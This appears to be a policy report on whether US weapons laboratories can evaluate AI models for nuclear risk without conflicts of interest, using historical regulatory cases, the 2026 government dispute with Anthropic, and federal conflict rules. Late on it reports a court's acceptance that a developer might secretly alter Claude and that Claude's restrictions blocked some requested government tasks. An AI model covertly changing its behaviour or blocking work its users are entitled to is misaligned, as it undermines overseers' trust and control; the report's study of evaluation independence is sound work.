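
- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
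- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover an honest audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings at those plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' own readings did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently invented readings that met the limit but were high enough to be believable.

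Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely reported compliance. The new rules cut that by some 80%, to about 5%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk because the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of plants' readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

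The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

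The weapons laboratories already have something like the central pool. Congress pays for NNSA's testing, and the developers' free and discounted services are small compared with the laboratories' budgets, so a laboratory has much less reason than a Gujarat auditor to invent a result. However, developers take part voluntarily and can still decline to be tested, a power the plants lost under the new rules.

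A repeat check would be easier for an AI model in that a saved copy stays the same, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But it would be harder in that two weapons scientists can honestly disagree about whether an answer would help a bomb maker, while two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney. An accurate report might also achieve less, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and NNSA has no such power over a developer.

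### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a predecessor of DOE, over a conflict of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had given the AEC three jobs: to continue the weapons programme, to promote commercial nuclear power, and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. They wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which grew out of the AEC's safety staff, so they may favour separate regulators. They also defend much of what the AEC did.

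The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's staff were more optimistic because the utilities had promised further tests. Before the review was finished, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

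Congress learned of the experts' report because Commissioner Thomas Murray disclosed its conclusions at a budget hearing in June. The AEC offered its congressional oversight committee a copy only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray dissenting, and added the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue one before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

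In 1957 Congress made the expert panel a statutory body, required publication of its reports on licence applications, and required public hearings. Congressional staff had also considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Much the same argument now supports keeping nuclear-risk evaluations at the weapons laboratories.

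A later dispute concerned the emergency systems meant to flood a reactor with water if it lost its coolant. The AEC moved money from research on this problem to developing breeder reactors, despite complaints from its safety staff and the expert panel. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break that had let the coolant out, without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress, and issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

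Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's regulators with careful work in other areas. In 1968, for instance, most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1% in gases. The staff also imposed requirements the industry opposed. The AEC's wish to promote nuclear power seems to have affected its priorities and its openness about bad news more than its routine supervision of plants.

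President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It replaced the AEC with the NRC, which took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new DOE in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). About 1,970 regulatory staff went to the NRC and 6,320 other employees to the research agency, according to a history of the AEC reproduced by ICAAD, a human rights group. The weapons laboratories also went to the research agency, so DOE inherited the AEC's promotional and weapons work but not its reactor licensing staff.

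The motives for the split were mixed. A White House memorandum on the bill, held by the Ford Library Museum, listed separating promotion from safety as a major purpose and called it a reform "long sought by many groups". President Nixon, who asked Congress for a new agency after the 1973 oil embargo, wanted to speed up the licensing of nuclear plants.

After the split, nobody responsible for developing reactors could overrule the safety regulators. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of an AEC-commissioned study that had rated the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires or dam failures. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it still failed to prevent the accident because independence had not given it the knowledge it needed.

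The AEC's structure is the closest match to DOE's today. Like the AEC, the Secretary of Energy is responsible for helping a technology succeed and, through NNSA, for judging its dangers. The AEC had a stronger motive to play down dangers in one respect, because companies might not have built reactors without its help, whereas AI developers would carry on without DOE. But the AEC's decisions were easier to challenge, because its construction permits were public and Congress could question the commissioners about them. NNSA issues no permits, so a manager who softened a finding about an AI model would leave no public decision to question, and an official who revealed the finding, as Murray did at the AEC, might be disclosing classified information.

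### How the laboratories judge their own warheads

The weapons laboratories have long judged products in which they have a stake. Los Alamos and Livermore assess nuclear explosives that they are responsible for and, in most cases, designed. A serious fault would embarrass the designers, although it might also bring in money for repairs or new facilities. The United States no longer conducts nuclear test explosions, so no one can resolve a disagreement about a warhead by detonating one.

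President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress later made it a legal requirement. A full cycle takes about 14 months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes how it works at Los Alamos:

1. Los Alamos and Sandia staff write a report on each weapon for which they are responsible. Laboratory managers, NNSA, Livermore and the military comment on drafts between March and July.
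2. A red team, which in this setting means a group of experts who challenge their colleagues' work, reviews the drafts, interviews staff and reports to the director in August.
3. Four teams from Livermore make their own assessments of the Los Alamos weapons, one for each type, and brief the Los Alamos director.
4. By the end of September, the director signs a letter to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. It must summarize the findings of the red team and the Livermore teams, and state whether the laboratory's scientific tools are adequate and whether the country needs a nuclear test.
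5. The two Secretaries add their own conclusions and send the letter to the President, who forwards it to Congress by 15 March.

The law forbids the Secretaries from changing the directors' letters. The President also receives a separate assessment from the head of Strategic Command, the military command that would use the weapons. The commander relies largely on a panel of experts, most of them retired from the laboratories and the armed services.

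Other rules protect the reviewers. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires each red team to include experts from both of the other laboratories. The version on GovInfo also gives the rival laboratory's teams access to all data from past nuclear tests and directs them to make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. GAO found that red team members could interview employees without first telling the laboratory's managers. But the red teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments, so they depended on the data the laboratory gave them.

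NNSA has also tried to prevent exaggerated warnings by instructing the laboratories not to use their reports on each weapon to argue for particular upgrades, facilities or new technologies. This makes it harder for a laboratory to benefit from an alarming result.

GAO described the process but did not assess how well it worked. The fullest public evaluation, the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), estimated that each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year, about half of them entirely internal. According to the National Academies, testimony on the study called the laboratories' peer review "basically healthy".

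Much of the value comes from Los Alamos and Livermore using different computer codes and different models of how materials such as plutonium behave. The laboratories have more reason to trust an answer if both get a similar one. If they disagree, they look for the cause, which is how they resolved some long-standing differences over plutonium. The National Academies recommended that the two laboratories keep their separate methods so they could continue to check each other.

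The study also found mistakes that insiders had missed. Sandia's reviews failed to catch a mathematical error in a safety signal for a warhead's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. Outsiders can therefore contribute even in a field where most of the knowledge is secret, if they are given clearance.

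Rivalry between laboratories can weaken over time. The National Academies reported concerns that the two design laboratories were becoming more alike as staff moved between them and NNSA encouraged them to share codes. In 1996 and 1997, two independent teams examined the W76, a submarine missile warhead, in an intensive review that took several years to complete. The laboratories later replaced this method with smaller, less formal reviews that they found less cumbersome.

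How the results are used also affects how frankly people speak. In the rival laboratory's yearly reviews, the detailed findings go to the director who asked for them, and no funding depends on the outcome. Laboratory directors thought this helped. By contrast, when the two laboratories competed to design a replacement warhead in the 2000s, each team criticized the other's design in front of NNSA and military officials. Both designs improved, but the exercise left bad feeling between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that lasted for years.

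This case applies to the laboratories' AI testing better than the others in most respects, because it involves the same laboratories, sponsor and secrecy, and the laboratories do not license anything. It shows that classified work can have serious internal critics, but not that the critics' judgments are right, since the laboratories have had no nuclear explosion to check them against for more than 30 years.

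Warhead assessment has two strengths that the known arrangements for testing AI lack. A rival laboratory has its own warhead codes, whereas all three laboratories share the OpenAI models on Venado. Strategic Command has a strong reason to want the truth about a warhead because it may have to rely on that weapon, but an honest nuclear-risk evaluation mainly benefits the public, who have no role in the process and no clearance.

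The reporting rules differ too. The yearly report to the President under Memorandum 25 resembled the directors' letters, but since the rescission no public rule guarantees that a laboratory's finding about an AI model will reach the President, or arrive unaltered if it does.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it relies on manufacturers' employees for part of the work. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its requirements. The FAA benefits from these engineers' knowledge of the aircraft, but they still work for Boeing.

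Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee's majority staff published its investigation's findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

According to AirInsight, the investigators found that the arrangement created "inherent conflicts of interest" and that Boeing's representatives had several times failed to give the FAA important safety information. Business Jet Traveler reported that in some cases a representative raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The committee also criticized Boeing for withholding other information that it had no legal duty to share.

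FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Those experts worked for the government and had no financial tie to the company.

Official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who did certification work, and that the FAA had known too little about MCAS. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation defended delegation as an effective part of the safety system. The House report was harsher in tone, perhaps partly because it came from the Democratic majority's staff. The inquiries are compatible if delegation can work well but fails when employees cannot safely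 report bad news to the regulator.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve new company employees who act on its behalf, supervisors may not interfere with their work, and manufacturers must disclose more safety-critical information. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit that employs these people had reduced opportunities to retaliate against them but had not eliminated them, because managers could still influence matters such as pay.

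The Boeing case is least comparable on employment, because the laboratory scientists do not work for OpenAI or Anthropic. Their approval is also not required to sell a model. The FAA relied on specialists from the company it regulated, whereas AI developers rely on NNSA's specialists for judgements that the developers cannot make.

How warnings were lost before the Boeing crashes is more relevant. A laboratory tester's concern may have to pass through a team leader, the laboratory's management and NNSA before it reaches the developer as a summary. The tester's pay and next assignment depend on a contractor whose managers may want the model for other projects. The concern could be lost at any of these stages without anyone lying. A lost concern would also be harder to discover afterwards than it was at Boeing, where the crashes led investigators to internal records. If an AI model helped someone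 with part of a nuclear plot, the authorities might never trace the help back to the model, let alone to a weak test.

### What the four cases predict for tests of AI models

The AEC and the FAA were publicly funded and did not depend on the companies for their income, yet at both agencies, officials with a stake in progress set aside doubts that specialists had raised. A distorted finding about an AI model is therefore more likely to arise after the test, when managers decide what to report and to whom, than when a scientist records the model's answers. Gujarat's auditors falsified their own readings, but they depended on their clients for work and almost nobody checked them.

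When the Gujarat auditors understated a plant's pollution, they usually reported it as just within the limit. If managers at a laboratory or NNSA were understating risk in the same way, the records would probably show an unusual number of models rated slightly below the threshold for concern. One such rating would prove nothing, and NNSA may have tested too few models for a pattern to appear, but someone with clearance could compare the ratings with the transcripts.

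Underfunding is the less visible danger. The AEC found it easier to move money out of safety research than to dispute results it already had. A similar shift would be hard to see in NNSA's budget, which does not list AI testing separately.

| Feature | Evidence that it matters | NNSA's tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's income does not depend on the verdict | Part of the package that cut false reports by about 80% in Gujarat | Present: Congress pays, though the laboratories also receive free and discounted services |
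| Someone else repeats the work | Part of the same package; rival laboratories do it for warheads | None known |
| Superiors do not need the product to succeed | Missing at the AEC, where commissioners set aside safety advice to avoid delaying a programme | Missing: the Secretary of Energy also runs the Genesis Mission |
| Experts' findings reach decision-makers intact | Required by law for warheads; missing in the Boeing case | No public rule since June 2026 |
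| Outsiders can see the work | A British reviewer caught an error that Sandia had missed | None known outside the government |

The evidence is strongest for the features at the top of the table, which were tested in an experiment, though it could not separate their effects. The evidence for the other features comes from a few histories in which many things changed at once. Still, the laboratories have most of these protections when they judge warheads, while only public funding is clearly present when they judge AI models. In that respect the present arrangement resembles the AEC in 1956, except that the AEC already had a panel of outside experts to put their doubts in writing.

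## What happened to testing when the government broke with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government broke with Anthropic, the developer whose models NNSA had tested most openly for nuclear risk. Within days, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and ordered the company to stop work. About a month later, a federal court blocked the government ban that had prompted the pause, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether testing resumed. This is the only public case in which a developer's status as a government supplier changed while its models were being tested for nuclear risk.

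### From a contract dispute to a government-wide ban

The dispute began with the Pentagon and did not concern NNSA's tests. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated surveillance with AI when they wrote existing law.

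On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out.

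Hegseth then announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and forbade any company that did business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system through something it supplies. In September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the label, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

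Nuclear weapons came up in the dispute. Salem, citing the Washington Post, reported that the two sides had clashed over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an intercontinental missile fired at the United States. The public accounts do not mention the red-teaming of Claude or Livermore's use of it.

### NNSA's order to pause

Agencies began cutting ties the same day. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. In early March, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used" and sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders, according to the District Court.

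DOE's public statement that week was milder. An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the department was reviewing its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Anyone who read only that statement would have assumed that work was continuing during the review. DOE does not appear to have published the result.

Testing probably paused in early March, though no one has confirmed it. NNSA's instruction, as quoted by the court, did not distinguish between using Claude and testing it. Red-teaming Claude involves using it, so the wording covers nuclear-risk evaluations as well as office work and physics. The stop-work orders, which require a supplier to halt work without ending the agreement, also suggest that testing was affected, because Anthropic's best-known work with NNSA was the testing and the nuclear classifier. But the court did not name the projects,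 and some of the orders may have concerned other work.

NNSA could have kept testing the models it already had. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. The same is presumably true of the copies in NNSA's Top Secret cloud. If the tests stopped, they stopped because of a government instruction. NNSA would still need Anthropic's cooperation to test each new model, especially a version without the usual safeguards.

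The President's ban applied only to the government, and businesses and the public kept using Claude. During the pause, the government may have stopped checking Claude for nuclear danger without making it any harder for a would-be bomb maker to use.

The pause also came at a bad time. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have disclosed whether NNSA tested Mythos for nuclear risk first. If NNSA would normally have done so, the pause covered some of the most important weeks for testing.

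### Livermore and the classifier

Livermore had been rolling out Claude to about 10,000 staff since July 2025. NNSA pays for most of the laboratory's work, so the pause should have applied to most of the laboratory's use of Claude. Livermore does not appear to have said publicly whether it switched Claude off, kept it for other sponsors' work, or later restored it.

Hegseth's order threatened the laboratories in another way, because they do some work for the Pentagon and defence companies are among the owners of the contractors that run them. Taken literally, the order would have made those contractors choose between military business and Claude.

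Government lawyers later retreated from this in court, saying the directives would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, including work for other federal agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That would let a laboratory use Claude on an NNSA project even if it could not use it on a Pentagon one.

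The classifier was better protected because Anthropic runs it on its own systems, so NNSA could not switch it off with a stop-work order. Anthropic also had good reason to keep it. But Anthropic is not known to have confirmed since the ban that the classifier is still running.

A long pause would do more harm to the classifier's upkeep. Without NNSA, Anthropic could keep using the 2025 list of warning signs, but its uncleared staff would struggle to tell whether a more capable model required new entries.

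Anthropic's system cards do not show whether testing ended. The Opus 4.6 card, which named NNSA as the tester, came out before the ban. The September card has no nuclear entry, but that does not prove testing had ended.

### What the courts changed for DOE

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. Only the California case involved DOE.

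On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) prohibited the agencies from carrying out the President's directive or maintaining any instruction based on it to "any officer, employee, contractor, or agent". A summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, lists DOE among the agencies covered. Lin delayed the order for seven days, so it took effect in early April.

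From then on, NNSA could not lawfully continue the pause on the basis of the President's directive, but it could resume the tests or find another reason to keep them paused. Lin restored the situation that existed before the ban and left the agencies free to take any lawful action that had been open to them then. The agencies had to report to the court by 6 April on how they had complied.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing the government's views on AI, and had denied it a fair process. DOE was one of eight agencies besides the Pentagon whose orders she found unlawful. Government lawyers had described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. Lin rejected this because the agencies had said they were carrying out the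 President's directive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she set aside the agencies' actions implementing the directive and barred them from enforcing it.

Two details in Lin's ruling suggest that NNSA's agreements with Anthropic lasted through the spring. Lin wrote that the defendants had complied with the injunction for more than five months. The government had also argued that Anthropic needed no further protection, partly because agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Neither detail shows that anyone at NNSA was testing Claude under those agreements.

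The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing some national security tasks. The court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

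This ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but requires nothing of DOE. The judges also accepted the fear that a developer might secretly alter the models it gives the government, which matters for testing because a tester could then not assume that the copy under test behaved like the one on sale. Lin had read the evidence very differently, writing that the government itself had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

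| Measure | Does it apply to DOE? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology | Yes | Blocked since early April; the government's appeal against the first injunction was still open in October |
| Pentagon designation under its own procurement law | No | Set aside on 27 August |
| Pentagon designation under the 2018 supply chain law | No | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |
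| NSPM-11, section 3(b), on ending contracts | Yes, for national security systems | In force; no known use by DOE against Anthropic |

The Washington case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a separate dispute in June, the administration made Anthropic disable its newest models over what the company called unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. That dispute has no known link to NNSA's tests. As of early December 2026, no publicly known order prevents NNSA from testing Claude, and there is no public confirmation that it is doing so.

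### The waiver for "test and evaluation arrangements"

On 5 June, while the first injunction was in force, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave agencies another way to stop dealing with a company. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but Breaking Defense interpreted it as an invitation to the whole AI industry except Anthropic.

In section 3(b) of the memorandum, the White House directs officials to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or substantially change it without the government's approval. The instruction applies to the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems, which would include the Secretary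 of Energy. It also covers subcontracts, which could matter because Anthropic made Claude available for government use through Amazon Web Services.

Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. Possible grounds include "test and evaluation arrangements", urgent operations and sharing intelligence on threats. Each waiver requires closer oversight and measures to reduce risk. The agency head must personally report it in writing to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

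The memorandum's ground for testing seems to fit NNSA's work well, since it covers cases where the government may need to examine a product it refuses to buy. The President's February order contains nothing comparable. But the memorandum does not define the phrase, which could also refer to the trials an agency runs before it adopts a system.

Even on the more generous reading, testing would be a temporary exception. The Secretary of Energy, who is also responsible for the Genesis Mission, would have to decide at least once a year whether to continue the testing, and then explain the decision to the White House. This would make it hard to plan a long-term programme that compares each new model with earlier ones.

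No agency is publicly known to have used the waiver for nuclear testing. Breaking Defense reported that the memorandum allows a waiver for Mythos, which the NSA was using, but this does not show that an agency granted one. A waiver could exist without the public learning of it, because waiver reports go to two White House advisers and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

NNSA may not need one. DOE is not known to have decided that Anthropic's conduct meets the test in section 3(b). The clause also refers to contracts, so it might not cover an unpaid agreement to test a model, although Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) summarizes it more broadly as covering "agreements". Lin's August ruling left agencies free to end contracts lawfully but barred them from carrying out the February directive.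 If DOE used section 3(b) to cut off Anthropic for the same reasons, it could expect another court challenge.

### How far testing depended on the supplier relationship

In this case, the government cut off the developer. Anthropic had not threatened to withdraw Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. NNSA's testers were caught up in a dispute over the terms on which a different department could use Claude.

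This is fairly strong evidence that testing models for nuclear risks had no protection from a procurement dispute, but weaker evidence that such testing needs a commercial relationship to work. NNSA began testing Claude more than a year before Livermore adopted it for its whole staff, and could in principle test a model that no agency buys. The problem in February and March was that officials treated every kind of contact with Anthropic's technology the same way.

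Agencies were more flexible when they wanted something from Anthropic. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model that was good at finding security flaws, and news reports cited by the District Court indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. If agencies could make an exception for Mythos, they could probably have made one for testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Some may have done so without announcing it.

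The case provides little evidence about whether a laboratory's stake in a model distorts its findings. No one has publicly alleged that NNSA softened a result about Claude, or exaggerated one after the ban. The pressure came from the White House and the Pentagon, and a laboratory that relied on Claude could have been harmed by it.

The government does not appear to have used a nuclear finding against Anthropic either. It justified the designation with a four-page memorandum, which Lin found was based mainly on distrust of the company and its public statements. An NNSA report that Claude could help a bomb maker would have been damaging, so its absence is slightly reassuring. But such a report would probably be classified and would have had little bearing on whether Anthropic might sabotage a military system.

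The ban may make other developers more wary of volunteering for tests. Anthropic had given NNSA access to successive models and helped turn the results into a safeguard, but it was banned anyway. Developers that hoped testing would earn them goodwill from the government now have less reason to take part. Those that want an independent check on their models have to consider that the government may suspend it for reasons unrelated to safety.

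## What conflict-of-interest rules require

Federal purchasing rules require the weapons laboratories to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning outside interests that could bias an organization's work for the government. The rules are strict about scientists who have a financial stake in a company whose model they are testing, but looser about a laboratory that depends on that company's models, because DOE decides whether the dependence matters and may accept it. DOE's own wish to adopt the models does not count as a conflict under these rules.

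### The duties of a federally funded research center

An agency sponsors a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), such as each of the weapons laboratories, to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as well. The center gets special access to government data, employees and facilities, and accepts special duties in return. These duties are in part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing. Under the rewritten part 35, published as *FAR Overhaul*, an FFRDC must:

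- conduct its business in a way that suits its special relationship with the government
- operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence
- be free of organizational conflicts of interest
- fully disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency

The rewrite moved these duties from section 35.017 to section 35.402 with little change in wording. The Department of Energy's *PF 2025-52 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 35* (2025) directs contracting offices to follow the new text instead of the codified regulation. The department also revised its own regulation on research contracts to match. Making the rewrite permanent requires formal rulemaking, which began in 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Comments on the proposal that includes part 35 were due by 19 October, according to PolicyRisk's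 *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying*.

DOE, as the sponsor, enforces the duties. Each of its sponsoring agreements can last at most five years, and DOE must review the laboratory before renewing the agreement. The review must consider whether the laboratory can maintain its objectivity, independence, speed of response and familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The Secretary of Energy, as head of the sponsoring agency, then decides whether to continue or end the sponsorship. The Secretary is also responsible for the Genesis Mission.

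An agency that sets up an FFRDC must also make sure the government has people who can "adequately and objectively evaluate the FFRDC's work", and must confirm this at each review. This requirement is hard to meet for nuclear-risk evaluations because NNSA relies on the laboratories for much of its knowledge of weapons. A federal official may be able to tell whether a test was well organized but not whether the laboratory scientist judged the model's answers correctly.

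### Three kinds of organizational conflict

Part 35 does not define an organizational conflict of interest. The FAR's general rules on these conflicts are meant to prevent contractors from holding conflicting roles that might bias their judgement and from gaining an unfair advantage over competitors. The rules cover nonprofit contractors as well as companies, and they list technical evaluations among the kinds of work most likely to create a conflict.

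In December 2022 Congress ordered clearer definitions. The Defense Department and two other agencies proposed them in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The proposal describes three kinds of conflict, which GAO had already used for decades in ruling on contract disputes:

- Impaired objectivity means that an organization has an incentive to give the government less than impartial advice. For example, a laboratory judges a model while the model's developer gives it free service.
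- Biased ground rules arise when an organization influences the requirements for a contract that it might win. For example, a developer helps NNSA write a test that later decides which company's model the agency buys.
- Unequal access to information means that an organization has non-public information from the government that would help it win a contract. For example, a developer working on a government test sees its rivals' scores before bidding.

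The 2025 rewrite of the FAR left these definitions for a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. They are still a good guide to how purchasing officials think about conflicts.

Only impaired objectivity concerns whether a finding about a model is right. Biased ground rules and unequal access concern fairness between companies, and the proposal is stricter about those. It would let a contracting officer, the official who manages a contract for the government, accept the risk of impaired objectivity if the benefit of using that contractor outweighed the risk and the agency could manage the remaining risk. The officer could not accept an unfair competitive advantage on those grounds. These priorities make sense for purchasing, where unfairness harms an identifiable losing bidder, but they suit nuclear-risk evaluation badly because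 a biased finding could endanger many more people than an unfair contest would.

### DOE's clauses and the operating contracts

DOE adds its own terms to the FAR, and the most important ones for the laboratories are in their management and operating contracts. DOE's long-standing conflict clause is meant to prevent bias from a contractor's financial, contractual, organizational or other interests. If the relevant facts change after DOE awards the contract, the contractor must immediately disclose the change in writing to the contracting officer. For operating contracts, DOE has also required limits on dealings between a laboratory's staff and the contractor's parent organizations.

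Universities and private companies own the contractors that run the laboratories, and these owners could profit if a laboratory steered work to them. If a parent company resold a developer's models and the laboratory then tested one, the conflict of interest would be clear. A laboratory's scientific dependence on a developer is a less familiar problem. The phrase "other interests" is broad enough to cover it, but DOE would have to choose to interpret it that way.

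The clause on technology transfer may fit AI partnerships better. Technology transfer is the work laboratories do with companies to turn research into products. The clause requires the contractor to have procedures for avoiding conflicts and submit them to DOE for approval. The contractor must also run DOE-funded projects in a way that avoids actual or apparent conflicts with work the government does not fund. If a developer helped pay for a joint project at Los Alamos, the laboratory would have to make sure the project did not compromise its tests for NNSA. It is less clear whether giving staff free use of a chatbot counts as technology transfer.

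The operating contracts also create an incentive that the conflict clauses do not address. NNSA grades each contractor's performance every year, and the contractor's fee depends partly on the grade. If NNSA's goals for a laboratory include rapid adoption of AI, the contractor has a financial reason to want the models to pass the laboratory's tests. A contracting officer would be unlikely to call this a conflict, because the purpose of the contract is to meet NNSA's goals.

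### What each form of partnership triggers

A laboratory and a developer can work together under several legal arrangements, and most of the conflict-of-interest checks that apply were not designed to protect a tester's independence.

| Form | How it works | Main conflict check |
|---|---|---|
| MOU | The parties state an intention to cooperate; the government buys nothing | None under purchasing rules |
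| Cooperative research and development agreement | A laboratory and a company contribute staff, equipment or knowledge to joint research; the company may contribute money, but the government may not pay the company | The laboratory's technology transfer procedures, plus agency standards of conduct |
| Paid work for others | The company pays the laboratory | DOE's approval, under limits set by the sponsoring agreement |
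| Software purchase | DOE or the laboratory pays the company | Mostly a check on the seller's conflicts |
| Gift of service | The company provides its product free | Rules on gratuities to individual staff; legal limits on what DOE may accept |

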